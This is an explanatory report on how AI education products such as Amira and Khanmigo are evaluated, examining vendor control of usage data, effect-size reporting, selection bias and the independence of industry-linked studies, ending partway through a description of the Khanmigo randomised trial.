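# Vendor-Supplied Data and the Independence of AI Effectiveness Studies

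## How an AI product's effects are measured, and who holds the data

An effectiveness study of an AI product tests whether people do better with the product than they would have done without it. Doing better might mean scoring higher on a test after using a reading tutor, or saving an hour with a program that drafts doctors' notes. Anyone who runs such a study needs to know who used the product and how things turned out for them. The company or non-profit that supplies the product (the vendor) has a stake in the findings, and it normally holds the records of use and sometimes the records of results too.

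A school district choosing an AI reading tutor might consider Amira, which listens to young children read aloud and gives them feedback. Its maker, Amira Learning, had statewide contracts in 10 US states by late 2025, according to *AI Tutors Are Now Common in Early Reading Instruction* (Schwartz, 2025). In a study across 12 Louisiana districts, students who used Amira scored higher on literacy tests than students who did not. Amira Learning commissioned the study from Instructure, which employs the researchers and also makes the Canvas learning platform. *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public Schools* (Shah, Scanlan and Wall, 2025) discloses the contract in its first sentence. Amira Learning's website lists the result under "Independent Third-Party Studies", next to the headline *Louisiana ESSA Study Validates Amira's Impact on Reading Growth*. The finding may well be right, but a superintendent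 deciding how much weight to give it has to find out who produced each of the numbers behind it.

The district has few other sources of evidence. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) searched for strong causal studies of generative AI in education and by November 2026 had found 52 worldwide, of which only five tested tools for students in American schools. Schools have adopted AI tools without waiting for more such studies. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit Khan Academy, went from 40,000 school students to 700,000 in a single year (K-12 Dive, 2025). *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) quotes Mark Schneider, who used to run the US government's education research institute, as saying that there is "always an asymmetry" between what providers and districts know.

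### From log to claim

The evidence for a claim such as "students who used the tutor read better" starts with a log. Each time a child opens the tutor, the software records events such as a login, a passage begun or a word misread. These records, called *usage data*, show who used the product, when, how much and for what. Instructure's guide for school districts, *How do I request usage data for running a Rapid Cycle Evaluation*, includes a sample file in which one student's row shows 244 minutes on the system and 4 questions completed. The vendor controls this step almost completely, because it decides which events the software records, and nobody can later recover an event that the software never stored.

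Someone then has to turn events into counts, which means deciding when a session ends if a child walks away from an open laptop, and how much activity makes someone a "user". Carnegie Learning's *Understanding the Data Definitions in Leadership Reports* defines a student as active in its maths program MATHia in a given week if the student has launched the program and navigated to a workspace, even without solving anything.

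A second sample file in Instructure's guide, with made-up students named after US presidents, shows how much the choice of usage measure can matter. "James Madison" logged in 23 times and spent nearly six hours in the program but completed no modules, which makes him a heavy user by minutes but a non-user by modules completed. "Thomas Jefferson" logged in 5 times, spent 32 minutes and completed one module.

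The vendor usually writes these definitions and also sets the recommended amount of use, known in the trade as "dosage". According to Digital Promise's *What Does EdTech Recommended Dosage Look Like in Real Classrooms?* (2025), dosage has no standard definition, and fewer than a third of districts report collecting any data on how often students use their tools or how well the tools work. Most districts would therefore struggle to check a vendor's count against their own.

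The researcher next links usage to *outcome data*, the records used to judge whether the product helped. For the student with 244 minutes, this might be a spring reading score of 61 out of 100. The district generally holds the test scores, and the vendor holds the minutes. Instructure's guide includes a template email that districts can use to request the usage data, with one row per user and an identifier that the district can match to its own records.

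Errors can enter when a vendor exports its data. The export may leave out students who barely logged in, for example, and the district will notice only if it checks the file against its class lists. Some districts set the terms of data sharing in a contract. Newark's school board approved a data-sharing agreement with Khan Academy in March 2024 to study whether Khanmigo was effective in some of its schools. By May the district was already looking to expand the tutor to all its schools, eSchool News (2024) reported.

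Even with a joined file, a study needs a comparison group to show that the tutor had any effect, because children's reading improves over a year anyway. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the product. A researcher might shuffle a list of 200 students, give the tutor to the first 100, and compare the two groups in spring. Chance tends to even out other differences between the groups, including things nobody measured, such as whether a parent reads with the child at night. In a *quasi-experiment*, something other than chance decided who got the product, so the researcher looks for a fair comparison. For example, the researcher might take 100 students whose schools bought the tutor and match each with a student at a school without it who had the same autumn score.

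Matching is weaker than shuffling because of *selection bias*, the error that occurs when the people counted differ from those left out in ways that affect the outcome. Suppose keen students score 60, the rest score 50, and the tutor has no effect. If only the keen students use it, users will outscore non-users by 10 points. Matching on autumn scores removes some of that gap, but not the part that comes from keenness itself. Comparisons of heavy users with light users are especially prone to this bias, and Schwartz reports that most of the research on Amira is of this type.

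For these reasons the What Works Clearinghouse (2022), the US Department of Education's service for grading education studies, reserves its top rating for designs with controlled assignment, such as randomised trials. A trial can lose that rating if too many students drop out before the final test. Quasi-experimenters must show that their groups were similar at the start, or adjust for the difference, and their studies can earn at most "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations". The Louisiana study, with 79,084 students in matched groups, received that rating in the Clearinghouse's review of *Amira Learning in Louisiana Public Schools* (2026).

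Districts have more control over the comparison group than over any earlier step, if they act before giving the product to everyone. Sumner County in Tennessee tried Coursemojo, an AI literacy tool, for five days in one classroom and then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, which left the other half as a comparison group. Many districts roll a product out to everyone instead. LearnPlatform's *IMPACT Analysis FAQs (Intermediate)*, from Instructure's evaluation service, describes how a district can then provide historical data for an analysis that sorts students into groups after the fact. If usage determines who goes into the treatment group, the results again depend on the vendor's definition of a "user."

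Then someone calculates an effect. Tests use different scales, so researchers convert the result to an *effect size*:

effect size = (mean of the treatment group − mean of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. If the tutored group averages 53, the comparison group averages 50 and the SD is 15, the effect size is 3 ÷ 15 = 0.2 SD.

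Whether an effect size of 0.2 is large depends on the scale used. Researchers long used the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rules of thumb, under which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that these thresholds are far too high for real schools. Across 747 randomised trials with standardised tests, Kraft found a median effect of 0.10 SD, and proposed calling effects under 0.05 small and those of 0.20 or more large. For early literacy tests, where effects tend to be larger, Kraft suggests raising these thresholds to 0.10 and 0.30. Amira Learning's *Using Amira to Increase Performance on DIBELS Reading Outcomes* reports that first-graders who used the Amira tutor scored about 2 percentile points above matched students, an effect size of 0.06. That is medium on Kraft's general scale but small on the early literacy scale.

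The analyst also has to decide whose results to average. The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being offered the product, including on people who never use it. If a district offers a tutor to 100 students, 40 of them use it and gain 5 points each, and the other 60 gain nothing, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 points. The *participation effect*, the average for those who used the tutor, is 5 points. Both figures are correct, but a vendor will probably advertise the larger one. Kraft gives a real case with human tutors, where the effect on maths scores was 0.23 SD for students who received the tutoring and 0.13 SD across all those offered it. A district that pays for a licence for every child should plan around the smaller figure.

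The vendor's usage data may not include students who never logged in. Estimating the intention-to-treat effect therefore requires a list of everyone who was offered the product, which the district has to supply.

Even the SD can be calculated from different groups of students. In Kraft's example, the gain is 0.23 SD when measured against the spread of scores in the control group, and 0.19 SD when measured against the wider national spread. Whoever runs the analysis makes all these decisions, and that could be a university team, the vendor's own staff or a contractor paid by the vendor.

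The last step is publication. A vendor that runs or commissions a study normally decides whether to post the result on its website and under what headline, unless a contract gives the researchers that right. A district has no easy way to learn about studies that were not published.

### What AI adds to the problem

Long before chatbots, vendors of educational software kept the logs on their own servers and defined who counted as a user. With a multiple-choice program, though, a count of minutes and right answers captures a good part of what happened. It captures much less with an AI tutor. Two students can each spend 20 minutes in the chat, one working through a misunderstanding and the other typing "idk" until the period ends. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, told K-12 Dive that Khanmigo transcripts contain a lot of "idk". Khan Academy could find this out from the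 transcripts, but a school that received only minutes and logins could not.

Outside researchers have no substitute for access to the vendor's usage records. Nicholas (2024) points out in *Grounding AI Policy* that much social media activity is public and leaves traces researchers can observe, whereas people mostly use general-purpose AI in private, one-on-one conversations. The records consist of chat logs, which contain the user's messages and the system's replies, and metadata, such as timestamps, session identifiers, the system version and any refusals. Anthropic (2026), which has piloted a way for outside researchers to analyse its users' conversations without reading them, acknowledges that data on real-world AI use is "concentrated in a handful of labs".

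Even full chat logs would not answer every question. Nicholas gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for an email requesting an unpaid payment. The email could be a phishing scam or an awkward note to an associate, and the log would look the same in both cases. Similarly, researchers can't tell from a tutoring log whether a teacher was standing behind the student, or whether the student could do the next problem alone.

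AI products also change while researchers are studying them. Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default on 29 January 2026, in the second year of a two-year trial, though *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) detected no resulting change in how often students messaged it. Vendors can make such changes overnight for every school at once. A tutor that runs on another company's model may also change when that company updates the model. The measured effect is then an average over several versions of the product, possibly none of them still on sale, and researchers can separate the effects of those versions only if the vendor tells them what changed and when.

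Districts can use contracts to claim ownership of chat logs. Allentown, Pennsylvania, requires AI vendors to agree that the logs remain the district's exclusive property, Sequeira reports. Ownership helps, but the district still needs the vendor to export the logs in a usable form, and it needs staff with the time and skill to analyse them.

### Why vendors hold data back

Vendors have some good reasons to restrict access to this data, and privacy is the most serious. Nicholas notes that people bring medical questions and private thoughts to chatbots, and that employees paste in confidential business data. In schools, the users are children. Deleting the name column from a file does not solve the privacy problem, because people identify themselves in their messages.

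Vendors also have a security reason not to publish logs, which can contain working methods for getting around a product's safeguards. Trade secrets are another concern, because a large archive of conversations is valuable to competitors. Nicholas cites a team at the University of California, Berkeley, that trained an openly available model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The training cost about $300, and the team estimated that the resulting chatbot reached roughly 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

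Nicholas also lists reputation as a reason for refusing access, since researchers might find that a product does harm or works less well than the company promises. The worry is understandable, but buyers have no reason to defer to it, because they want to know about these problems. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a vendor refused access to protect privacy or to avoid embarrassment.

Privacy, security and trade secrecy are strong reasons for a vendor not to share transcripts with strangers. They are much weaker reasons not to give a district a table of its own students' minutes and logins, since the district already holds those students' names and test scores. For many of the calculations above, that table is all the district needs from the vendor.

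## What makes a study independent

A district that has a full table of its students' minutes and logins still relies on the vendor for part of its evidence. Most studies of AI products combine outside evidence with the vendor's own, and people can disagree about whether a given study is independent.

In a large study of the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to test whether the two platforms had changed users' political attitudes. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence" and that it had not paid them. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor who observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and explained why to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the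 Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta was talking mainly about money, while Wagner was concerned mainly with data and permission.

A study is independent of a vendor to the extent that the vendor could not have changed the result. A vendor can gain the power to change it by paying for the study, choosing its question and design, producing the data, analysing the data, controlling publication, or deciding whether the researchers get access again. A study can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

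### Six ways to depend on a vendor

Money is the most familiar tie between researchers and vendors. The academics in the Meta study refused to take any from the company, which their co-chair Joshua Tucker called "crucial to our independence" (quoted in Kurt Wagner, 2020). Meta still covered the cost of the study, but the academics had to find their own money for research assistants and a PR firm. Michael Wagner doubts that researchers in many other countries could afford to do the same.

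Control over the question matters because buyers may not learn what they want to know from an honest answer to a narrow question. The academics working with Meta chose the study's design, within limits. They could test the effects of deactivating people's accounts or showing them posts in chronological order. Some also wanted to invent new features and test whether these affected polarisation, but Meta refused. A vendor of AI tutors could similarly limit a study by agreeing only to a comparison with no extra help. The Khanmigo trial used a harder comparison, since 14 of its 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of the comparison group's sessions.

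*Data dependence* is a study's reliance on usage or outcome data that only the vendor can produce or check. A study can have this problem even when its funding is independent of the vendor. Social Science One, which gave academics access to Facebook data, got its research funding from non-profit foundations. According to its *Facebook Project FAQ*, Facebook could block a publication only if it broke the law or endangered users' privacy. But Facebook supplied the data, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers waited almost two years for it. They had already produced several papers when they learned that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but the researchers had no other source to compare the data with.

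A company can also fund a study without supplying the data. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biosecurity risks, takes money from AI companies for some of its assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results. It chooses the methods, runs the tests itself and keeps some of the questions secret from the companies. A vendor of AI tutors could pay a university to run a trial in which the school district assigns the groups at random and gives its own test.

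A vendor may produce a study's data, analyse it, or do both. In the Meta study, the academics could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it over a shared screen, but they never had individual users' data on their own computers. Academics who work with social media companies often get raw data by becoming temporary employees. This group refused because they would have had to take Meta's pay. Refusing kept their funding independent of Meta but made them more dependent on the company for data.

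Control over publication ranges from a veto to a right to read the draft, and timing can matter too. Meta's researchers recommended finishing four experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed. Wagner notes that this order had innocent reasons, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in top journals. Even so, the first headlines largely cleared Facebook. If the results of an AI tutor study were delayed by six months, a district could sign a contract before seeing them.

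Finally, a researcher who is free to publish this year may still want the vendor's data next year. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. Researchers with six or more of these papers almost always had recent ties to a technology company through funding, collaboration or employment. The team could not tell whether the ties help scientists become prominent or companies seek out prominent scientists. A company can benefit without threatening anyone if it keeps working with researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour it, which philosophers of science call *industrial selection*.

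### Honesty, accuracy, disclosure and peer review

A dependent study can be honest and correct. Wagner judged the Meta papers rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not be a model for others. A university team with no ties to a vendor can still run a sloppy trial on 30 students and get the wrong answer.

Disclosing a tie does not remove it. The Louisiana study of Amira would rest on the same usage data with or without its disclosure. Many ties also go undisclosed. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues could identify an industry tie in 20% of the social media papers from the published article alone, and in 49% once they added public records. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties recent enough that the journals' rules called for disclosure.

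Vendors sometimes offer peer review as a sign of impartiality. According to Stanford University (2026), two Khan Academy employees and researchers from Toronto and Stanford wrote a paper in *PNAS* on the effects of Khan Academy's maths practice software. In *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, one of the employees, Yamkovenko, cites the journal's 13% acceptance rate and credits the paper's success partly to its "impartial approach". Peer reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense, but they rarely rebuild the data. The *Replication Package for "Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World"* (2025) contains the paper's code but not the data, which belong to Khan Academy and the testing company NWEA. Anyone who wants the data has to request them from Yamkovenko.

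Reviewers and editors can also have industry ties. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues found recent industry ties for about 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals had published. Editors with such ties handled about a third of the papers that went through an academic editor.

### The argument for giving dependent studies less weight

The argument has four steps:

1. The vendor gains from a favourable result.
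2. The vendor makes choices about the data that affect the result.
3. Outsiders cannot check those choices.
4. The result therefore deserves less weight, even if nobody has acted dishonestly.

Vendors can reply, with good reason, that they need true answers because they cannot improve a product they misunderstand. Khan Academy runs frequent experiments on its tutor. In one, covering 1.04 million tutoring threads, it found that skipping unnecessary maths checks cut response time by about 0.3 seconds without hurting accuracy. It has also published bad news. In *Learning in the Open*, Khan Academy promises to be transparent about what is not working, and Oreopoulos and Low note that its leaders have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students.

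Vendors have mixed motives, but their motive to find a good result is strongest in the studies that buyers rely on. An experiment on response times compares two versions of Khan Academy's tutor, and Khan Academy can offer schools whichever one performs better. When researchers compare the tutor with no tutor, they may find that schools should not buy it. A vendor may want to know that privately without wanting to advertise it. Even when outsiders run the study, the vendor has a reason to prefer some numbers over others. In a blog post about the Khanmigo trial, Khan Academy reported the average effect of 0.06 SD and then recommended a different estimate, 0.14 SD, as the more important one.

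Reputation might still keep vendors from acting on that motive. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, an experiment on advisers with conflicts of interest, found that concern for reputation reduced self-serving advice, whereas disclosure made the advice worse. A vendor caught inventing test scores would lose customers. However, most of the choices that matter in an effectiveness study, such as defining an active user as someone with 30 minutes a week rather than 10, would not embarrass a vendor or lose it a contract.

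Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues give an example of how much an ordinary choice, the rule for statistical significance, can matter. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1). The 2020 election study used a stricter rule, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested. It estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, and treated the result as not significant. Under the rule in the well-being study, the result would have counted as an effect, so two defensible rules can lead to opposite conclusions. This is poor evidence that Meta rigged anything, because the outside academics controlled the design of the election study.

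Another objection is that insiders know the data best, so outsiders who work without them will make mistakes. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), accepts that a company's assessment of its own AI system benefits from access to relevant material, and considers both internal and independent evaluation important. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example from the company's pilot with outside researchers. Staff withheld the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because they strongly suspected that a misworded prompt had produced misleading categories. Outsiders who saw only the totals could easily have missed the problem.

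But insiders' knowledge helps only if they share it. For one paper in the Meta study, the academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused to provide it for individuals. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees told him the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

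Insiders at the vendor can make a study more accurate without making it easier to check. Studies vary widely in whether outsiders can check the vendor's choices, and the argument for involving insiders most often fails on this point. For example, a district that holds both the class lists and the test scores can recalculate the average effect of offering an AI tutor without using the vendor's data.

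A positive result deserves less weight when outsiders cannot check it. Suppose there are 200 AI tutors, of which 100 work. Independent trials give positive results for 80 of the working tutors and 10 of the others, so a positive result is right 80 times out of 90, or 89% of the time. If vendors instead control the data, and their choices turn 30% of the negative results into positive ones, the working tutors yield 86 positive results (80 plus 30% of 20) and the others yield 37 (10 plus 30% of 90). A positive result is then right 86 times out of 123, or 70% of the time.

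These numbers are invented, but Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) reason similarly in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*. Their model estimates how likely a finding is to be true, given the test's statistical power and any bias from a conflict of interest. That bias can arise without anyone lying, because researchers who hope for a certain answer can make a series of reasonable decisions that each slightly favour it.

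A dependent study may be better than no study. In the example, a district with no evidence would put the chance that a tutor works at 50%, and the vendor's positive result raises it to 70%, so ignoring the study would waste information. The study does harm if the district treats the 70% as 89%, or if everyone concludes from it that an independent study is unnecessary.

On the same assumptions, vendor control of the data is no reason to discount a disappointing result. When vendors control the data, 14 working tutors and 63 useless ones get negative results, so a negative result is wrong 18% of the time, the same rate as in the independent trials, where the numbers are 20 and 90. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports both a positive and a disappointing result from the company's own randomised study of over 300 college students. Those offered ChatGPT's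 study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary online resources, but OpenAI could not distinguish the groups in neuroscience. Readers have more reason to discount the microeconomics result.

People already apply large discounts of this sort. Barrios and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how much they believed various research findings, then told them about a possible conflict of interest and asked again. Trust fell by 20% when a study used proprietary data. It fell by 52% if the company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12% if the company had given up that right. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by only 44%. The survey measured trust rather than actual bias, so these discounts could be too large or too small.

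Buyers discount even an honest vendor's results because they cannot tell them from biased ones. Honest vendors therefore have a good reason to let outsiders check their results.

### Four hard cases

The Khanmigo trial and the *PNAS* paper both concern Khan Academy but differ on almost every condition. The other two cases come from AI companies. OpenAI is developing learning measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative, and is testing them with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Anthropic's pilot let three outside groups study how people use Claude. OpenAI also runs a research network called the Learning Lab, whose findings help inform its products, according to the SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

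| Case | Money | Question and design | Data | Analysis | Publication | Future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo trial (Oreopoulos and Low) | Foundations and research councils | Researchers | Test scores from the district, usage from Khan Academy | Researchers | Researchers registered the study in advance | One author also publishes with Khan Academy staff |
| *PNAS* paper (Yamkovenko) | Khan Academy employs two authors | Joint | Khan Academy and NWEA | Joint, with public code | Vendor staff are co-authors | Through Khan Academy |
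| Learning measures (OpenAI) | OpenAI runs the programme | OpenAI with two universities | Chats and tests in ChatGPT, plus some school records | OpenAI's automated graders | OpenAI, alongside partners | Learning Lab members can work with OpenAI's technical teams |
| Claude pilot (Anthropic) | Anthropic paid for the data runs | Outside researchers, with technical help | Anthropic | Claude sorts the chats, researchers interpret the totals | Researchers, after a limited review by Anthropic | Anthropic chose groups it already knew |

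The Khanmigo trial is the most independent of these studies, but only for some of its findings. The researchers randomly chose which grades would get the tutor, and the district gave the test, so Khan Academy could not have changed the main result by editing its logs. The finding that students seldom wrote to Khanmigo relies on Khan Academy's message records, but it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

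Anthropic gave its partners more control over the questions than OpenAI seems to give its own, and Anthropic's partners are free to publish inconvenient results. But they never saw the conversations, so they could not compare Claude's labels with what people had written. OpenAI's partners may be better able to check the company's graders where schools can supply exam scores and classroom observations.

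## Which users are counted

The Khanmigo trial counted all remedial maths students in the grades randomly assigned to the tutor, whether or not they used it. Many studies of educational software count far fewer people because they report results only for *use as recommended*, meaning for students who used the software at least as much as the vendor recommended.

### One student in twenty-one

In 2024 the education adviser Laurence Holt collected four results of this kind for maths programs in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. Studies had found effect sizes of 0.20 SD for DreamBox in 2016, 0.22 for i-Ready in 2019, 0.26 for Khan Academy in 2022 and 0.14 for IXL in 2023. Holt calls these gains impressive but asks why American maths scores have not risen, given how many schools use the programs. Part of the answer is that each figure describes only the students who used the program as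 recommended. For Khan Academy, 4.7% of students met the recommended minimum of 30 minutes a week. Holt writes that the shares for the other programs are similarly low, but he doesn't give figures. He adds that vendors tend to put the share in a footnote if they report it at all.

The Khan Academy figure comes from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, a paper by three of Khan Academy's own researchers, Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Hill. MAP Accelerator is a version of Khan Academy that uses a student's MAP Growth test scores to choose what the student practises. The researchers had records for 181,359 students in 99 districts during the 2020–21 school year, and sorted the students by average weekly use between the autumn and spring tests.

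| Weekly use | Students | Share of all students | Estimated extra growth in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74,328 | 41% | Left out of the comparison |
| Under 15 minutes | 82,393 | 45% | Comparison group |
| 15 to 29 minutes | 16,051 | 9% | 0.15 SD |
| 30 minutes or more | 8,587 | 5% | 0.26 SD |

The 0.26 comes from comparing 8,587 students with a much larger group who barely used the program (a median of 1.7 hours in the whole year). The researchers sensibly left out the non-users, who had started the year with quite different scores and may have lacked a computer or an internet connection. But a district that buys the program for everyone will have students like these too.

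If the estimates for both heavier-using groups are exactly right and no other students gained anything, the average gain across all 181,359 students is about 0.026 SD, a tenth of the headline figure.

The scale also makes the result look a little larger. Grimaldi and colleagues measured the effect in standard deviations of *growth* between autumn and spring, while most studies use standard deviations of scores. Students' gains over a year usually vary less than their scores do, so the same number of points produces a larger effect size. The 0.26 is therefore not directly comparable with an effect size for scores.

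Thirty minutes a week may still be a reasonable recommendation, since a class could reach it with one dedicated period a week. But the phrase "as recommended" can mislead when it appears without the percentage of students who met the recommendation. In the announcement of the study by NWEA, which makes the MAP Growth test, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, said that students who used the program "as recommended" had made larger gains than projected. The statement is accurate, but a superintendent who hears it will probably picture a typical class rather than the one student in 21 who used the program that much.

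Federal rules give buyers little protection here. According to Holt, programs bought with federal Title I money for low-performing schools must have evidence from at least 300 students, but the rules set no minimum for the share of all users those students represent. A vendor with 100,000 users could qualify with results from 0.3% of them.

### What heavy users would have gained anyway

Averaging over everyone gives the right answer only if the figure for the heavy users is right to begin with. It may not be, because of selection bias. The difference between heavy users and other students has two parts:

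observed gap = effect on heavy users + the difference they would have shown anyway

In an invented example, a district offers a program to 1,000 students, and 50 of them become heavy users. The program raises those 50 students' scores by 0.05 SD and does nothing for the rest. The 50 would have been 0.21 SD ahead without the program, because they are more motivated or have better teachers. The reported gap is then 0.05 + 0.21 = 0.26 SD. The average gain per student offered the program is 50 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0025 SD, about a hundredth of the reported figure, even though every number the vendor reported is accurate. Researchers can observe the 0.26 SD gap but have to estimate how much of it would have existed without the program, and most disputes about these studies are about how good that estimate is.

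Heavy users might have been ahead anyway, for many reasons. Hilary Yamtich, a fourth-grade teacher in Oakland who ran her own study, told Holt that more motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan Academy. Some pupils have parents who push them to do their homework. Teachers matter at least as much. The DreamBox study found that differences in use had more to do with what teachers and schools did than with students' preferences, and in Grimaldi and colleagues' data the teacher, school and district together accounted for 57% of the variation in use. A teacher who is organised enough to set aside a weekly session for the software may well also be better at teaching fractions.

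Family income is a less reliable predictor of heavy use. A study of another maths program, Zearn, in Washington, DC, found that the heaviest users were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. In the Khan Academy study, however, 56% of heavy users went to high-poverty schools, compared with 52% of all students. If the bias in that study comes from keen teachers, adjusting for income would therefore do little to remove it.

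Grimaldi and colleagues used reading scores to test for this problem. A maths program should have little effect on reading, but students who used it more also improved more in reading. The researchers called this pattern "problematic" because it suggested that something other than the program separated the groups. They then subtracted the reading gap from the maths gap, a method called *difference-in-differences*. For example, if heavy users had grown by 0.3 SD more than light users in maths and 0.1 SD more in reading, the estimated effect would be 0.2 SD. The published 0.26 is the result of this subtraction, so it is a much better estimate than a raw gap.

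The estimate can still be too high. The subtraction removes advantages that help in both subjects, such as a quiet place to study, but, as the authors acknowledge, it does not remove an advantage in maths alone. An enthusiastic maths teacher is one such advantage. The authors take the larger estimate for 30 minutes than for 15 as a sign that the program works, but it could also arise because a higher threshold leaves a more select group of classrooms.

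The bias can also make a useful program look useless. If a school gives a program mainly to children who are struggling, the heavy users would have been behind anyway. This happened to a small extent in Tennessee, and it affects how to interpret the Khanmigo result.

Khan Academy has since criticized the simple version of this comparison, writing in a post about a later study that claiming success by comparing high-usage with low-usage students is "not good science". In *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, Khan Academy's summary of its own evidence, Grimaldi lists the 2022 study under correlational research and leaves out the 0.26.

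### Comparing teachers with themselves

*Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (*PNAS*, 2026), by Taryn Eames, Emma Brunskill, Philip Oreopoulos and two Khan Academy employees, was a serious attempt to do better. According to the newsletter On EdTech (2026), its dataset contains 490,000 observations of 214,000 students, taught by 11,000 teachers in 1,000 schools over three years.

As Yamkovenko explains, the researchers first assigned each student the average use of the other students in the class, rather than the student's own use. A child who practises at home every evening therefore counts as no more exposed to the program than a classmate who doesn't.

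That leaves differences between classes, which might reflect better teachers. So the researchers compared each teacher with the same teacher in other years. Suppose a teacher's class averages 5 hours on Khan Academy one year and 15 the next. If the program helps, the students should do better in the 15-hour year. The teacher's general skill can't explain the improvement, because it was there in both years. The researchers also compared students with themselves over time, which takes out lasting differences in motivation. (Economists call these adjustments *fixed effects*.)

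A class that practised for 6.6 hours over the year, or about 11 minutes a week, scored 0.031 SD higher than it would have with no practice, a gain of roughly 0.005 SD per hour. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice time, so the researchers projected a gain of 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week. Higher-achieving students gained most, partly because they practised more and got through more skills.

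Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* reports that the straight line surprised Brunskill, who had expected students to need some minimum amount of practice before they benefited. The line suggests that 30 minutes is a convenient target, not a threshold, and that Holt was slightly too pessimistic about the other 95%, who probably gain something. But 0.031 SD is a small effect even on Kraft's lenient scale.

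What could still go wrong is a change in the same year as the change in use. The authors ran three checks for this:

- Teachers in the same school tended to change their use together, which points to school policy and away from individual teachers having a good year.
- Changes in maths practice did not go along with changes in reading scores.
- The results were essentially the same when the researchers used the average for the whole school in place of the class.

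These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from individual teachers improving, but they are weaker against a school-wide change that affects only maths. If a principal hires a maths coach in the same year that the school starts pushing Khan Academy, all the maths teachers' use rises together, reading scores do not change, and the school-wide average shows the same result as the class average. The study would then attribute some of the coach's effect to the software. Nobody knows how often this happened. Brunskill says that the study was not a randomised trial and that other factors could have affected the result.

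Outsiders can investigate only part of this because the paper's replication package contains the code but not the data. They can see every statistical choice made after the dataset was finished, but they cannot test whether schools that hired maths coaches account for the result, or check how the company converted clicks into practice time. A participating district could check its own rows, since it has its own test scores and knows what else changed in its schools that year.

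The academic authors also have ties to Khan Academy beyond this paper. Brunskill sits on its research advisory board, a fact Stanford added to its article in an editor's note. Grimaldi and colleagues thanked Brunskill and Oreopoulos for advice on the 2022 study. These ties are not evidence of bias, and the *PNAS* estimate is far less favorable than the earlier one.

A vendor's summary can shift the focus of even a careful estimate back to the heaviest users. Grimaldi's evidence page gives the *PNAS* result as gains of 0.09 to 0.18 SD for students who increased their use by 30 minutes a week or 60 skills a year. The lower figure is the projection for recommended use. The upper one seems to be for skills, and classes that master 60 more skills in a year may be learning faster for other reasons. The page omits the estimate of 0.031 SD for a class with 6.6 hours of practice, which is the best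 guess for a district that does not change how it uses the program.

### The Khanmigo trial

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties. Oreopoulos and Low ran one in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. The students were below grade level in maths and already attended daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

In each school, the researchers randomly selected one or two of the three grades. Students in those grades spent their remedial maths sessions on Khan Academy, where they could also use Khanmigo. The other grades continued with their usual mix of worksheets, small-group teaching and other maths software. Selecting whole grades kept the two kinds of session apart, since few teachers taught both an assigned and an unassigned grade. It also made the estimates less precise, because the trial had only 53 randomly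 assigned groups.

The money came from the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research centre known for randomised trials. Khan Academy advised on the platform, helped the district set up accounts and supplied usage data under an agreement it arranged. The district supplied scores from the MAP Growth test, which it gives all its students each term. The researchers also registered the state maths test as a main outcome, but its results are still to come.

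The researchers excluded two of the original 20 schools, one because staff had moved students between grades in breach of the random assignment and the other because it had too few staff to run the remedial sessions. As a check, they added the first school back, using a model to work out which students should have been in the sessions. The estimated effect per term rose only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.043 SD.

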